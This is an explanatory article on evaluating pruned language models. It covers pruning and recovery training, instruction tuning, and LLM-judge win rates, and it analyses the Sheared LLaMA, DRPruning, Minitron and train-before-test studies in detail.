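# Comparing instruction-tuned pruned language models by win rates from LLM judges

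## Background: pruned models, instruction tuning and judged win rates

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Pruning makes a trained language model smaller by removing some of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that it takes less computing power to run. To show how good the pruned model still is, many researchers compare it with another model. They train both models on the same set of requests and answers, give both the same new requests, and ask a third language model, the judge, which answer is better. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. It depends on which model the pruned one is compared with, the training each model had, the requests, and how well the judge's choices match the quality of the answers.

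### Pruning and recovery training

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero anywhere in the network. It can zero a large share of them with little loss of accuracy, but an ordinary processor takes as long to multiply a matrix with scattered zeros as one without zeros. *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026) explains that speed gains usually require special hardware or software. *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation* (2025) describes semi-structured pruning, which zeroes weights in a regular pattern, such as two in every four, that some chips can use to speed up computation.

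Structured pruning removes whole parts of a model, such as layers (the successive stages that process the text), attention heads (the units inside a layer that relate tokens to one another) or dimensions (entries in the lists of numbers that the layers pass along). The result is an ordinary but smaller model that runs faster on ordinary hardware. This raises the question of how it compares with other models of its size.

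To decide what to cut, researchers usually run a small set of sample texts through the larger model, the parent model, and score its parts. One score for layers is Block Influence, which Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *ShortOPD*, used to prune models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. It compares the list of numbers entering a layer with the list leaving it:

Block Influence = 1 − average cosine similarity between a layer's input and its output

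A layer with a value near zero barely changes its input, and pruning removes the layers with the lowest values first. *ReCal* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a common scheme for pruning within a layer. The scheme scores each channel (one unit of a layer's feed-forward part) by its average contribution over all the sample tokens, then keeps only the highest-scoring channels, up to a fixed number per layer.

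Such scores take little compute, but they do not guarantee a working model. Jiang and colleagues removed about a quarter of Qwen3-8B's eight billion parameters and tested the result on six benchmarks of mathematics, science, instruction following and code. The parent averaged 51.3%, while the pruned model averaged 9.7% with the best of four existing selection rules. Fine-tuning on answers written by the parent raised this to 33.8%, and a second stage, in which the parent corrected the pruned model's own answers token by token, raised it to 35.5%. The selection rule also mattered a great deal. After identical recovery, models pruned with the four rules averaged between 18.6% and 35.5%.

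Most pruning pipelines therefore include a recovery training stage, as *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) observes. Recovery training is any further training after pruning that aims to regain lost ability, and it takes three main forms.

Continued pre-training resumes the original task of predicting ordinary text. *Sheared LLaMA* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2023) used 0.4 billion tokens for pruning a seven-billion-parameter model and 50 billion for continued pre-training of the pruned model.

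In distillation, the pruned model learns to match the probabilities that its parent, called the teacher, assigns to each possible next token. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), a model cut from 15 billion parameters to 4 billion recovered better this way than by conventional training with the same amount of computing. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral AI made a family of released models by pruning a 24-billion-parameter parent to 14 billion, training the smaller model by distillation, and repeating the process to reach 8 billion and then 3 billion.

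Fine-tuning is the lighter option because it uses a small dataset and often trains only a small set of added weights. The recovery stage in *TriSP* (2026), for example, consists of two passes over 25,000 samples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with answers. Recovery on Alpaca is also a form of instruction tuning, so the pruned model has already been trained to answer requests before any comparison begins, while the model it is compared with may not have been.

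### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A base model is a model trained only to predict text. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), GPT-3 learned to predict the next word of internet text, not to perform the task a user wants. A base model asked for a tiramisu recipe may well continue with a request for a cake recipe, because a list of requests is plausible text. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) lists the typical failures of base models: repeating the question, inventing further questions, adding background instead of answering, and answering incoherently or unhelpfully.

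Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and responses so that the model answers requests. As Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, set it out, training adjusts the weights to minimise

average over all pairs of −log p(response | instruction)

where p is the probability the model gives to the written response once it has read the instruction. The quantity falls as the model comes to find the example responses likely. About a thousand well-chosen pairs can be enough.

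Instruction tuning has a large effect on judged comparisons. Hewitt and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, on 1,030 pairs, and the untuned original won 2.4% of the time against the tuned version. Untuned OLMo-7B won 4.7% against its own tuned version. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that greater size did not make up for a lack of tuning. People preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

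Most of the gap between the base model and the tuned one comes from the form of their answers, so the base model's 2.4% win rate is not a measure of what it knows. Hewitt and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B on the responses alone, without the instructions, so that it never saw which answer belonged to which request. Its win rate against the fully tuned version was 43.3%. They then left the base model's weights unchanged and combined its predictions with three hand-written rules, which slowly raised the probability of ending the text, penalised repetition and shifted the probabilities of 15 words. With these rules, the win rate was 24.4%. A judge comparing a base model with a tuned one is therefore mainly detecting which of them was tuned. Comparing two base models is not much better, since the judge often has to choose between two texts that are not answers.

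Some researchers get around the problem by putting worked examples in the prompt. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) uses three, because base models "do not reliably follow zero-shot instructions" (instructions without examples). Examples help only partly. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, a tuned version of GPT-3, to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and still in 71% when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. InstructGPT was also trained on human preferences, so not all of that gap is due to instruction tuning. Researchers usually address the problem by tuning both models before comparing them.

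A pruned model can be a base model or an instruction-tuned one. Mistral AI releases each Ministral 3 size in both forms, while Zhang and colleagues pruned a Qwen3 model that was already instruction-tuned. Researchers who report a win rate have to state which kind of model they started from.

### Perplexity and multiple-choice accuracy

Before anyone asks a judge, a pruned model has usually been through two cheaper tests. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts a text that it did not see in training:

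perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × sum of log p(token | all tokens before it) )

Here N is the number of tokens in the text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. In one of the smaller trials by Xia and colleagues, perplexity was 10.29 straight after pruning and 7.32 after 4.4 billion tokens of further training.

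Multiple-choice accuracy is the share of questions on which the model gives the correct option a higher probability than any other listed option. Testing software computes these probabilities without having the model write out an answer.

In both tests the model only assigns probabilities to existing text, so neither shows whether it can write a sound answer. Pruning can harm writing much more than it harms scores on such tests. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers of a Llama model and fine-tuned the pruned model on the original model's answers. It kept nearly 90% of the original's score on multiple-choice tests but 63.4% on tasks where it had to produce the text. Zhang and colleagues removed 4 of 36 layers from a Qwen3 model, without recovery training, and its success rate on a set of programming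 problems dropped from 75.0% to 2.7%.

### The judge and the win rate

A judge is a language model that researchers use to compare two answers or score a single one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) calls these methods pairwise comparison and single answer grading. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers, and either picks the better answer or declares a tie. Single answer grading scales better when there are many models, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. However, it can miss small differences, and the scores tend to shift when researchers change the judge. The two methods can also disagree. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) notes that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, yet not prefer the first when comparing them directly.

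The win rate summarises the pairwise verdicts. With ties counted as half a win,

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / number of comparisons

Suppose a pruned model and its rival each answer ten prompts, and the judge prefers the pruned model's answer six times, prefers the rival's twice, and calls two ties. Counting each tie as half a win, the pruned model's win rate is (6 + 1) / 10, or 70%, and the rival's is 30%. Two equally good models would each score 50%. Some researchers leave ties out, which would give the pruned model 6 / 8, or 75%, so readers need to know how ties were counted before comparing two published figures. With so few prompts, changing a single win to a loss would lower the pruned model's rate from 70% to 60%.

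The win rate counts slight and strong preferences equally. It also depends on the opponent, so a model that wins 70% of its comparisons with a weak model may be worse than one that wins 40% against a strong model. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *AlpacaFarm* by comparing every model with the same reference model. They defined the win rate as the expected frequency with which the judge prefers a model's output to the reference's.

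### Where judged comparison came from

The preferences that Ouyang and colleagues reported came from contractors hired to read the answers. In March 2023, the Vicuna Team (2023) used GPT-4 as the judge instead. The team had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model, Vicuna, on conversations that users had shared, and wanted to compare it with ChatGPT and other models. They prepared 80 questions in eight categories and had GPT-4 score pairs of answers, giving each answer a mark out of ten. Vicuna's total was 638, which is 92% of ChatGPT's 693, and the team opened its announcement with the claim that Vicuna had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In a footnote, they called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". They also warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and mathematics.

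Two more careful studies followed within the year. Dubois and colleagues assembled 805 instructions from five public test sets and found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters 65% of the time, while the raters agreed with one another 66% of the time. Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and found that GPT-4 matched human preferences in more than 80% of cases, again about as often as people matched each other. The two studies' agreement rates are not comparable because the answers and the raters differed. Matching the level of human agreement is a modest standard in the first study, where raters disagreed about a third of the time.

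Researchers adopted LLM judges largely because of cost. Dubois and colleagues put the price of 1,000 simulated judgements at $6, about a fiftieth of what human raters cost, and LLM judges require no recruiting or waiting. Researchers also needed a way to assess responses to open-ended requests, such as those for a travel blog post or advice, which have no single right answer that a program could check. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference text, and a good answer may share very few. Pruning researchers, including Xia and colleagues, took up the method almost at once, and it remains in use. *Ministral 3* includes results for the instruction-tuned models on Arena Hard and WildBench, two collections of open-ended requests with a language model as judge.

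### The procedure in order

A full comparison has nine steps.

1. Prune the parent model to the size wanted.
2. Recover lost ability through further training, and record the data and the amount.
3. Choose a rival, such as another model of the same size.
4. Tune both models on the same instruction data.
5. Collect answers from both to the same prompts, under the same settings.
6. Judge each pair of answers in both orders, since a judge may favour whichever comes first.
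7. Correct for the judge's other known errors, such as a liking for long answers.
8. Compute the win rate and its uncertainty.
9. Check the result against other measures and against human raters.

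## The Sheared LLaMA comparison and the choice of opponents

A win rate measures different things depending on the opponent. If a pruned model beats a same-size model trained from scratch, that is evidence that pruning is a good way to get a small model. A match against the unpruned parent measures how much ability the pruned model has lost. A match against a model pruned by another method, with everything else equal, compares the two methods. Xia and colleagues used same-size opponents in all the judged comparisons of their Sheared LLaMA models, and other researchers later reused the design to compare pruning methods.

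### How Xia and colleagues set up the comparison

Xia and colleagues pruned LLaMA2-7B, a base model from Meta with 6.7 billion parameters, into models with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. They chose the shapes of the small models before pruning. The smaller one has the same number of layers and the same width as Pythia-1.4B, and the larger one matches INCITE-Base-3B on both. They reasoned that the makers of existing models had probably already found shapes that balance quality and speed. Pythia-1.4B and INCITE-Base-3B were later used as opponents, so two of the four judged matches are between models with similar architectures.

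To reach a chosen shape, the researchers gave every layer, attention head and dimension a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that scales its output. They trained the masks and the weights together on 0.4 billion tokens, with a penalty for keeping too many or too few parts. For the attention heads in one layer, the penalty is

penalty = λ × (heads kept − target) + φ × (heads kept − target)²

Here "heads kept" is the sum of the masks, and training adjusts λ and φ to increase the penalty while the count is off target. At the end, the researchers kept the parts with the highest masks and removed the rest.

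They then trained each pruned model on 50 billion tokens of RedPajama, an open imitation of the data behind the first LLaMA models. RedPajama has seven domains, including web pages, books and code. Every 400 steps the researchers measured the model's loss in each domain (the average of −log p per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity) and changed the mix:

new share of a domain ∝ old share × exp(loss − reference loss)

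Sheared LLaMA adjusted its mix of training data according to how far the model's loss on each source was above a reference loss. It set the difference to zero if the loss was already below the reference. The reference was an estimate of the loss that a LLaMA2 model of the same size would have had if Meta had trained one. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, this adjustment raised the share of C4, a collection of web text, from 15% to 49.2% and cut the share of code from GitHub from 4.5% to 0.8%.

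For the judged comparison, the researchers tuned the pruned models and their opponents on 10,000 instruction-response pairs from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT and then shared. Princeton NLP, the research group that released the tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model, says in its model card that the pairs come only from the first turn of each conversation. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers to 1,000 other ShareGPT instructions, judging each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers averaged the two rounds.

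### The four win rates

The pruned models won all four matches. The table also gives each model's average on the 11 benchmarks that Xia and colleagues used.

| Pruned model (benchmark average) | Rival (benchmark average) | Rival's training tokens | Pruned model's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheared LLaMA 1.3B (51.0) | Pythia-1.4B (48.9) | 300 billion | 57.4% |
| Sheared LLaMA 2.7B (56.7) | INCITE-Base-3B (54.7) | 800 billion | 63.5% |
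| Sheared LLaMA 2.7B (56.7) | OpenLLaMA-3B v1 (55.1) | 1 trillion | 56.6% |
| Sheared LLaMA 2.7B (56.7) | OpenLLaMA-3B v2 (55.7) | 1 trillion | 54.3% |

The higher a rival's benchmark average, the more often it won against the 2.7-billion-parameter model. This is some evidence that GPT-4, the judge, was responding to quality, though there were only three rivals.

The paper omits several things readers need to judge how reliable these figures are. It gives no error bars, which matter most for the 54.3%, and does not mention ties. No humans checked GPT-4's verdicts on these answers. The paper also doesn't report the length of the answers, although judges tend to favour longer ones and it praises the larger model's answers as "long, coherent, and informative". No pruned model was judged against LLaMA2-7B, so the win rates don't measure how much quality was lost in pruning.

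### A same-size model trained from scratch

Xia and colleagues wanted to know whether pruning could produce a competitive small model with much less computing than training one from scratch, so models of the same size were suitable opponents. The pruned models used 50 billion tokens, 5% of what OpenLLaMA used. The paper's headline figure is 3%, because the 2.7-billion-parameter model already matched OpenLLaMA-3B v2 on the benchmarks after about 31 billion tokens, roughly a thirty-second of what OpenLLaMA-3B v2 used.

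Producing the 2.7-billion-parameter model also took little machine time. At the speeds Xia and colleagues report, training it on 50 billion tokens takes about 180 hours on 16 GPUs, or 2,900 GPU-hours. Pruning is much slower per token, but it uses 0.4 billion tokens and so adds only about 60 GPU-hours. In their post announcing the models, Xia and colleagues say that LLaMA2-7B took 184,320 GPU-hours to train.

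It is debatable whether a pruned model's training total should include its parent's training. LLaMA2-7B was trained on 2 trillion tokens before pruning. With those included, each pruned model's total is about 2.05 trillion tokens, at least twice that of any of the four judged rivals. A sceptic could argue that the pruned models won because they inherited more training.

Xia and colleagues address the objection in an appendix. When they submitted the paper, no model with 1.3 or 2.7 billion parameters had been trained on 2 trillion tokens, so they had no fair comparison. TinyLlama-1.1B, released soon afterwards, provided one. It was trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens, more than the parent and pruned models used together, but averaged 50.0 on the benchmarks, against 51.0 for the pruned 1.3-billion-parameter model. Xia and colleagues consider this strong evidence that pruning may be inherently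 more efficient.

The reply works if the budget is measured in tokens. It is weaker if the budget is measured in computing, because a token costs more to process in a larger model. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens:

- LLaMA2-7B: 6.7 billion × 2 trillion = 13.4 (in units of 10²¹)
- TinyLlama: 1.1 billion × 3 trillion = 3.3
- the added training of the pruned 1.3-billion model: 1.3 billion × 0.05 trillion = 0.065

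The pruned model took about four times as much compute as TinyLlama if its parent's training is counted, and about 2% as much if it isn't. TinyLlama is also slightly smaller and was trained on different data. The pruned model's lead is narrow, at one point on a benchmark average. The Sheared LLaMA paper says in its main text that the pruned model outperforms TinyLlama, but calls the two "comparable" in its appendix.

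Which count to use depends on who is deciding. A team that can download LLaMA2-7B for free has no reason to count the training Meta did. A company that must first train its own parent model has to include that training, though it can divide the total among several pruned models, and the parent is also useful on its own.

Two other experiments in the paper bear on the objection. In one, Xia and colleagues pruned LLaMA1-7B, which was trained on 1 trillion tokens, the same as OpenLLaMA, to 1.3 billion parameters. The resulting model was only a little worse than the one pruned from LLaMA2, so the good result does not seem to depend on a parent trained on 2 trillion tokens.

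The other experiment is a fairer test because it compares two models of the same size and family. The researchers pruned LLaMA1-13B to 7 billion parameters, trained it further on RedPajama, and compared its loss with that of LLaMA1-7B, which Meta had trained from scratch. The pruned model had lower loss in four domains, by up to 0.078 on GitHub code, and higher loss in three, by up to 0.106 on C4. The average difference over the seven domains is about 0.004, which is close to a draw. The pruned model may have had an advantage, since its last training data came from the same collection as the test texts. A draw is still a good result for anyone who already has the larger model, because the pruned model needs much less new training. The paper does not report a judged comparison of this pair.

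Xia and colleagues also did not have GPT-4 compare the pruned model with TinyLlama. Their 2023 workshop version has the same four win rates and does not include TinyLlama. The later version adds TinyLlama only to the benchmark results, so the reply to the objection relies entirely on benchmarks.

### The parent model

A match against the parent shows how much worse the answers will be if a user replaces the large model with the pruned one. Xia and colleagues give only benchmark scores for this comparison. The parent, LLaMA2-7B, averaged 64.6. The 2.7-billion-parameter pruned model scored 88% of that, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 79%.

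These percentages make the loss look smaller than it is, because guessing gets some multiple-choice answers right. On MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge with four options per question, guessing gives 25%. The parent scored 46.6% and the 2.7-billion-parameter model 26.4%. The smaller model kept 57% of the parent's score but lost almost all of its advantage over guessing. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require a written answer, the score fell from 13.7% to 2.4%.

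Comparisons with same-size opponents could not have revealed this. Every opponent of the 2.7-billion-parameter model scored between 25.9% and 27.0% on MMLU, so the pruned model's score looked normal for its size. When both models lack the knowledge to answer a question, a judge has to choose between them on other grounds, such as fluency or layout.

In return, the pruned models generate text faster. On one A100 GPU, the parent generated 37 tokens per second, the 2.7-billion-parameter model 47, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model 62. The larger pruned model is about 27% faster than its parent, which is less than its size would suggest.

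When an LLM judge compares a pruned model with its parent, both should be tuned on the same pairs. The pruned model's win rate will usually be below 50%, but this doesn't measure how much quality it lost. A parent whose answers were always slightly better would win every comparison, so a pruned model that wins 20% may have lost a little quality on most prompts or a great deal on some. Scores on tasks with checkable answers help distinguish these cases.

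### Another pruning method on the same data

Comparing two pruning methods fairly requires holding the parent model, final size, recovery data and amount of training constant. Xia and colleagues did this with an earlier method, LLM-Pruner. They matched the number of parameters (excluding the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into numbers), used about 6 billion tokens of the same data for both models, and switched off their own scheme for adjusting the data mix. Their model reached a perplexity of 6.85, against 7.09 for LLM-Pruner, and generated 58 tokens per second against 43. LLM-Pruner cannot remove whole layers or reduce the width that runs through the model, so it had to make all its cuts inside the layers, which left an inefficient shape.

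Models of the same size can run at different speeds, so matching opponents by size rather than speed can change which one wins. CoFiPruning, another earlier method, allows each layer to have a different shape. After the same 0.4 billion tokens of pruning, its 1.3-billion-parameter model had a better perplexity than Xia and colleagues' model, 9.1 against 10.3, but ran more slowly, at 51 tokens per second against 58. Xia and colleagues estimate that about half a billion more tokens of training would close the perplexity gap, but the speed difference would remain.

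Neither of these comparisons used a judge, but *DRPruning* (Deng, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) used one to compare two methods. It follows the Sheared LLaMA recipe, with the same parent, target shapes and number of tokens, but changes how the data mix adapts during training. It predicts the reference loss from the model's own progress in each domain instead of estimating it from larger LLaMA2 models. It also limits how far the mix can move from a reference mix, which slowly shifts towards the domains where the model is doing badly.

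The released Sheared LLaMA models used different recovery data, so they were not suitable for testing this change. Deng and colleagues write that the data filtering was insufficiently documented and that they could not reproduce the 2.7-billion-parameter model's results with either of the two datasets they tried. They therefore trained their own version, ReSheared, on the data they used for DRPruning.

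The judged comparison follows the earlier design, with 10,000 ShareGPT pairs for tuning and 1,000 instructions for testing. GPT-4o chose the better output, A or B, with no option for a tie. The researchers randomized the order of the answers so that each model appeared equally often in each position. The headline win rate of 55.4% is the average of four matches, one against the released model and one against the reproduction at each of two sizes.

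| DRPruning model (benchmark average) | Rival (benchmark average) | DRPruning's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B (46.99) | Released Sheared LLaMA (45.37) | 56.6% |
| 1.3B (46.99) | ReSheared (46.18) | 53.7% |
| 2.7B (51.63) | Released Sheared LLaMA (52.53) | 54.8% |
| 2.7B (51.63) | ReSheared (50.72) | 56.5% |

Only the two matches against ReSheared test the method alone, and their average win rate is 55.1%. The other two mix the effects of the method and the data. The two averages happen to be close, but the data can make a large difference on benchmarks. At 2.7 billion parameters, ReSheared scored 1.81 points below the released model, although both used the same pruning method. DRPruning's advantage over ReSheared was about half that, at 0.91 points. These benchmark scores are averages over 15 tasks, so they are not comparable with those of Xia and colleagues.

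The choice of parent can also matter more than the choice of method. When Deng and colleagues pruned LLaMA2-13B instead of LLaMA2-7B to the same two sizes, the benchmark averages fell by 1.2 and 1.1 points. The larger parent probably gave worse small models because the researchers had to cut more of it away and had the same number of tokens to repair the damage.

In the third match, the judge's results conflict with the benchmark scores. The released Sheared LLaMA had the higher benchmark average, 52.53 against 51.63, yet GPT-4o preferred DRPruning's answers in 54.8% of comparisons. The released model also scored higher, 89.3% against 86.0%, on a second test that Deng and colleagues built, in which a model chooses the better continuation of a sentence. GPT-4o may have picked up a quality that multiple-choice tests don't measure. It may also have responded to the length or style of the answers,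 but there is no way to tell without figures on either.

The benchmark evidence for the method itself is weak. Deng and colleagues repeated the comparison with ReSheared using five wordings of each task and found a statistically significant advantage for DRPruning at both sizes. At 2.7 billion parameters, the advantage averaged 1.20 points. Most of that comes from one task, WSC, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. DRPruning scored 52.3% on it and ReSheared 37.1%, but the questions are yes-or-no, so guessing would score about 50%. Over the other 14 tasks, the average advantage is 0.2 points. The judged win rates of 53.7% and 56.5% are therefore an important part of the case for DRPruning, and they have no error bars.

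### A small model with the same further training

Someone with enough compute to train on 50 billion tokens could further train an existing small model instead of pruning a larger one. If the pruned model beats that further-trained model, then pruning gave the better starting point. This is a stricter test of whether pruning is a good use of compute than a comparison with the original small model.

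Xia and colleagues continued training INCITE-Base-3B and compared its benchmark accuracy with the pruned model's. INCITE started with higher accuracy but soon stopped improving, and the pruned model overtook it. They acknowledge that their training setup for INCITE may not have been the best. Its learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, was a tenth of the pruned model's, and this could have limited its improvement.

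An earlier experiment by the same researchers controlled the data better. The training data for the Pythia models is public, so the researchers could prune a Pythia model from about 400 million parameters to 160 million and retrain it on the data the whole family had used. With 10 billion tokens, the pruned model scored 43.51, almost the same as the 43.56 of Pythia-160M, which had 300 billion tokens. With 33 billion, it reached 45.78. Pythia-160M with the same further training was ahead at first but fell behind later. The researchers call these results very preliminary, and the models are much smaller than those people now use as assistants.

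Deng and colleagues got the opposite result with Qwen2, a family of multilingual models from Alibaba. They pruned Qwen2-7B to 1.8 billion parameters, then gave the pruned model and Qwen2-1.5B the same kind of further training on text in eight languages. Qwen2-1.5B averaged 52.35 on the benchmarks, while the pruned model averaged 51.87 despite being larger.

The two findings are compatible. Xia and colleagues had suggested that the advantage of pruning grows with the gap between the parent and the existing small models. In 2023, LLaMA2-7B was far ahead of any public model with 3 billion parameters. Qwen2-1.5B was already a strong model for its size, so there was less to gain from pruning a larger parent. A win over the small models of 2023 is therefore weak evidence that pruned models would beat the better small models that came later.

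### Pruned models from NVIDIA, Mistral AI and others

Companies that release pruned models face the same choice of opponents. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* compares NVIDIA's Minitron models on benchmarks with their 15-billion-parameter parent, NVIDIA's previous 8-billion-parameter model, models of similar size that others had trained from scratch on trillions of tokens, and models from other pruning methods. NVIDIA compared only base models, so it excluded Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft. This avoids the problem of unequal tuning, but it also means that the results do not show how well the models answer requests.

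NVIDIA's next models show that the result of a comparison can depend on the stage of training. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) describes two ways of halving Llama 3.1 8B. One version keeps all 32 layers and makes them narrower, and the other keeps the width and removes 16 layers. Both versions come from the same model and are about the same size, so comparing them tests whether it is better to reduce width or depth.

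Shrestha and colleagues tested the public 16-layer version, which NVIDIA had trained by distillation on about 94 billion tokens. It solved 23.9% of the GSM8K problems and 15.3% of the tasks in MBPP+, a set of programming exercises. These scores are 49.2% and 34.3% of the unpruned model's. NVIDIA had reported much stronger results, but only after fine-tuning on mathematics and code, instruction tuning, and training on preferences, none of which the public version had received. A researcher who tuned it lightly and compared it with a fully trained assistant would be measuring the effects of the missing training as well as the pruning.

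*Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a small model, Mi:dm 2.0 Mini, made through two rounds of pruning and distillation. The first round produces a model about half the size of the parent, and in the second round both this model and the parent serve as teachers. The paper reports testing this strategy on smaller stand-in models before using it at full scale. Such tests can compare pruning methods on equal terms with less compute, provided that the results carry over to the larger model.

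Mistral AI's case for pruning, according to *Ministral 3*, is that repeated pruning and distillation takes significantly less computing than training each small model from scratch, and that a single run through the training data produces all the sizes. The company also gets three products from one parent, Mistral Small 3.1, which strengthens the argument for not counting most of the computing used to train that parent.

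Mistral AI's judged scores on Arena Hard and WildBench reflect the combined effect of pruning, distillation and the company's instruction tuning. They are therefore more useful to a customer choosing between finished assistants than to a researcher who wants to know how good the pruned model is as a starting point. The researcher can instead tune one of Mistral's base versions and another company's base model of the same size on the same data, as Xia and colleagues did.

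## Instruction-tuning the models before comparing them

Tuning a pruned model and its rival on the same data prevents a judge from favoring one just because it was tuned. It also reduces the unfairness that can arise when one base model's training prepared it much better for a test than the other's did. With pruned models, however, a little tuning can repair the damage a judge would notice first while doing much less to restore lost knowledge.

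### Unequal preparation

Developers now often mix question-and-answer material into a model's pre-training data, so a base model may already have trained on many test-like questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They don't consider it cheating, since the model doesn't see the actual test questions. They say that Qwen and Olmo 1.7 had instruction data in their pre-training, and that the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 used benchmark scores to help choose their data mixes.

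To measure the effect, they fitted a formula to the scores of 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters:

accuracy = chance accuracy + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Models trained after November 2023 outscored older models with the same pre-training compute by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. This estimate takes into account the amount of compute at which models begin to beat guessing. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, the newer models' lead was half a point on each test and not statistically significant.

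The models still differed after so much fine-tuning. Accuracy still rose with pre-training compute, and the formula fitted the scores more closely than before. The researchers also created the unfairness on purpose. They tuned copies of the larger of the older models on the task data, which gave the copies a lead of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. When they tuned both groups further, the lead shrank to 0.6 points.

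Much of the newer models' advantage seems to come from familiarity with a question format. On ARC and HellaSwag, two other multiple-choice tests, they had no significant lead in the usual version, which compares the probabilities of possible continuations. They had a large lead when the researchers rewrote the same questions to list all four options and ask for a choice.

A pruned model presumably inherits this kind of practice from its parent. If someone prunes a Llama 3 model and compares it, untuned, with an older model of the same size, part of the difference may come from Meta's training data rather than from pruning.

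### Rankings before and after the same tuning

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested the remedy on a larger scale. Train-before-test means giving every model the same fine-tuning before evaluation. They took 61 models from six families, none larger than about 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks, and fine-tuned each model on each benchmark's training questions. That made 1,464 tuned models. They then asked how far any two benchmarks agree on the ranking of the models, using Kendall's τ:

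τ = (pairs of models in the same order on both benchmarks − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Without tuning, the average τ was 0.52, so two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order. Tuning raised the average τ to 0.76, or agreement on about 88% of model pairs, and agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Putting five worked examples in the prompt without tuning raised the average τ only to 0.61.

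The choice of benchmarks flatters the method somewhat. The researchers left out five on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with tuning. The bigger qualification for pruning research is that the rise to 0.76 depends on comparing models of very different sizes. A 14-billion-parameter model beats a 70-million-parameter one on almost anything. Zhang and colleagues also grouped the models by size, and agreement was much lower within each group:

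| Model size (billions of parameters) | Average τ without tuning | Average τ with tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |

Tuning helped in every group, but some groups contain as few as five models. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two benchmarks agreed on the better model in only about 64% of pairs even after tuning, where chance would give 50%. Pruned models are usually compared with others of the same size, so a researcher who tunes both models and finds that one wins on one test should not expect it to win on every other test.

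There is also an argument from incentives. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, treat a public ranking as a game. Each developer has a model of some underlying quality and can spend extra effort on preparing it for the test. The payoff is

payoff = reward for the model's rank − cost of the extra effort

They prove that ordinary evaluation generally has no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer would gain by changing only its own effort. A little more preparation can lift a model past the one ranked just above it, whose developer then has a reason to respond. If the organiser first tunes every model by the same amount, there is exactly one equilibrium under mild conditions. In that equilibrium, developers make no extra effort and the models are ranked by underlying quality.

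Instruction-tuning the models before comparing them helps because further training has diminishing returns. In a case study on one benchmark, the organiser's tuning took 3,000 training steps, and a developer would then have needed at least 384,668 more, about 128 times as many, to change the order of the models. Researchers who want their pruned model to win have a similar but weaker temptation to add chat data to its recovery training. Tuning both models afterwards should reduce any advantage this gives.

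None of these three papers used general chat data or an LLM judge. The tuning was specific to each benchmark, and in 22 of the 24 benchmarks in the train-before-test study, the model only assigns probabilities to given answers. The ShareGPT recipe is fairly similar in one respect, since its tuning pairs and test instructions come from the same source. But a benchmark has an answer key, so a model can't raise its score by sounding better. An LLM judge may reward answers that sound better, so the case for tuning before a judged comparison rests partly on analogy.

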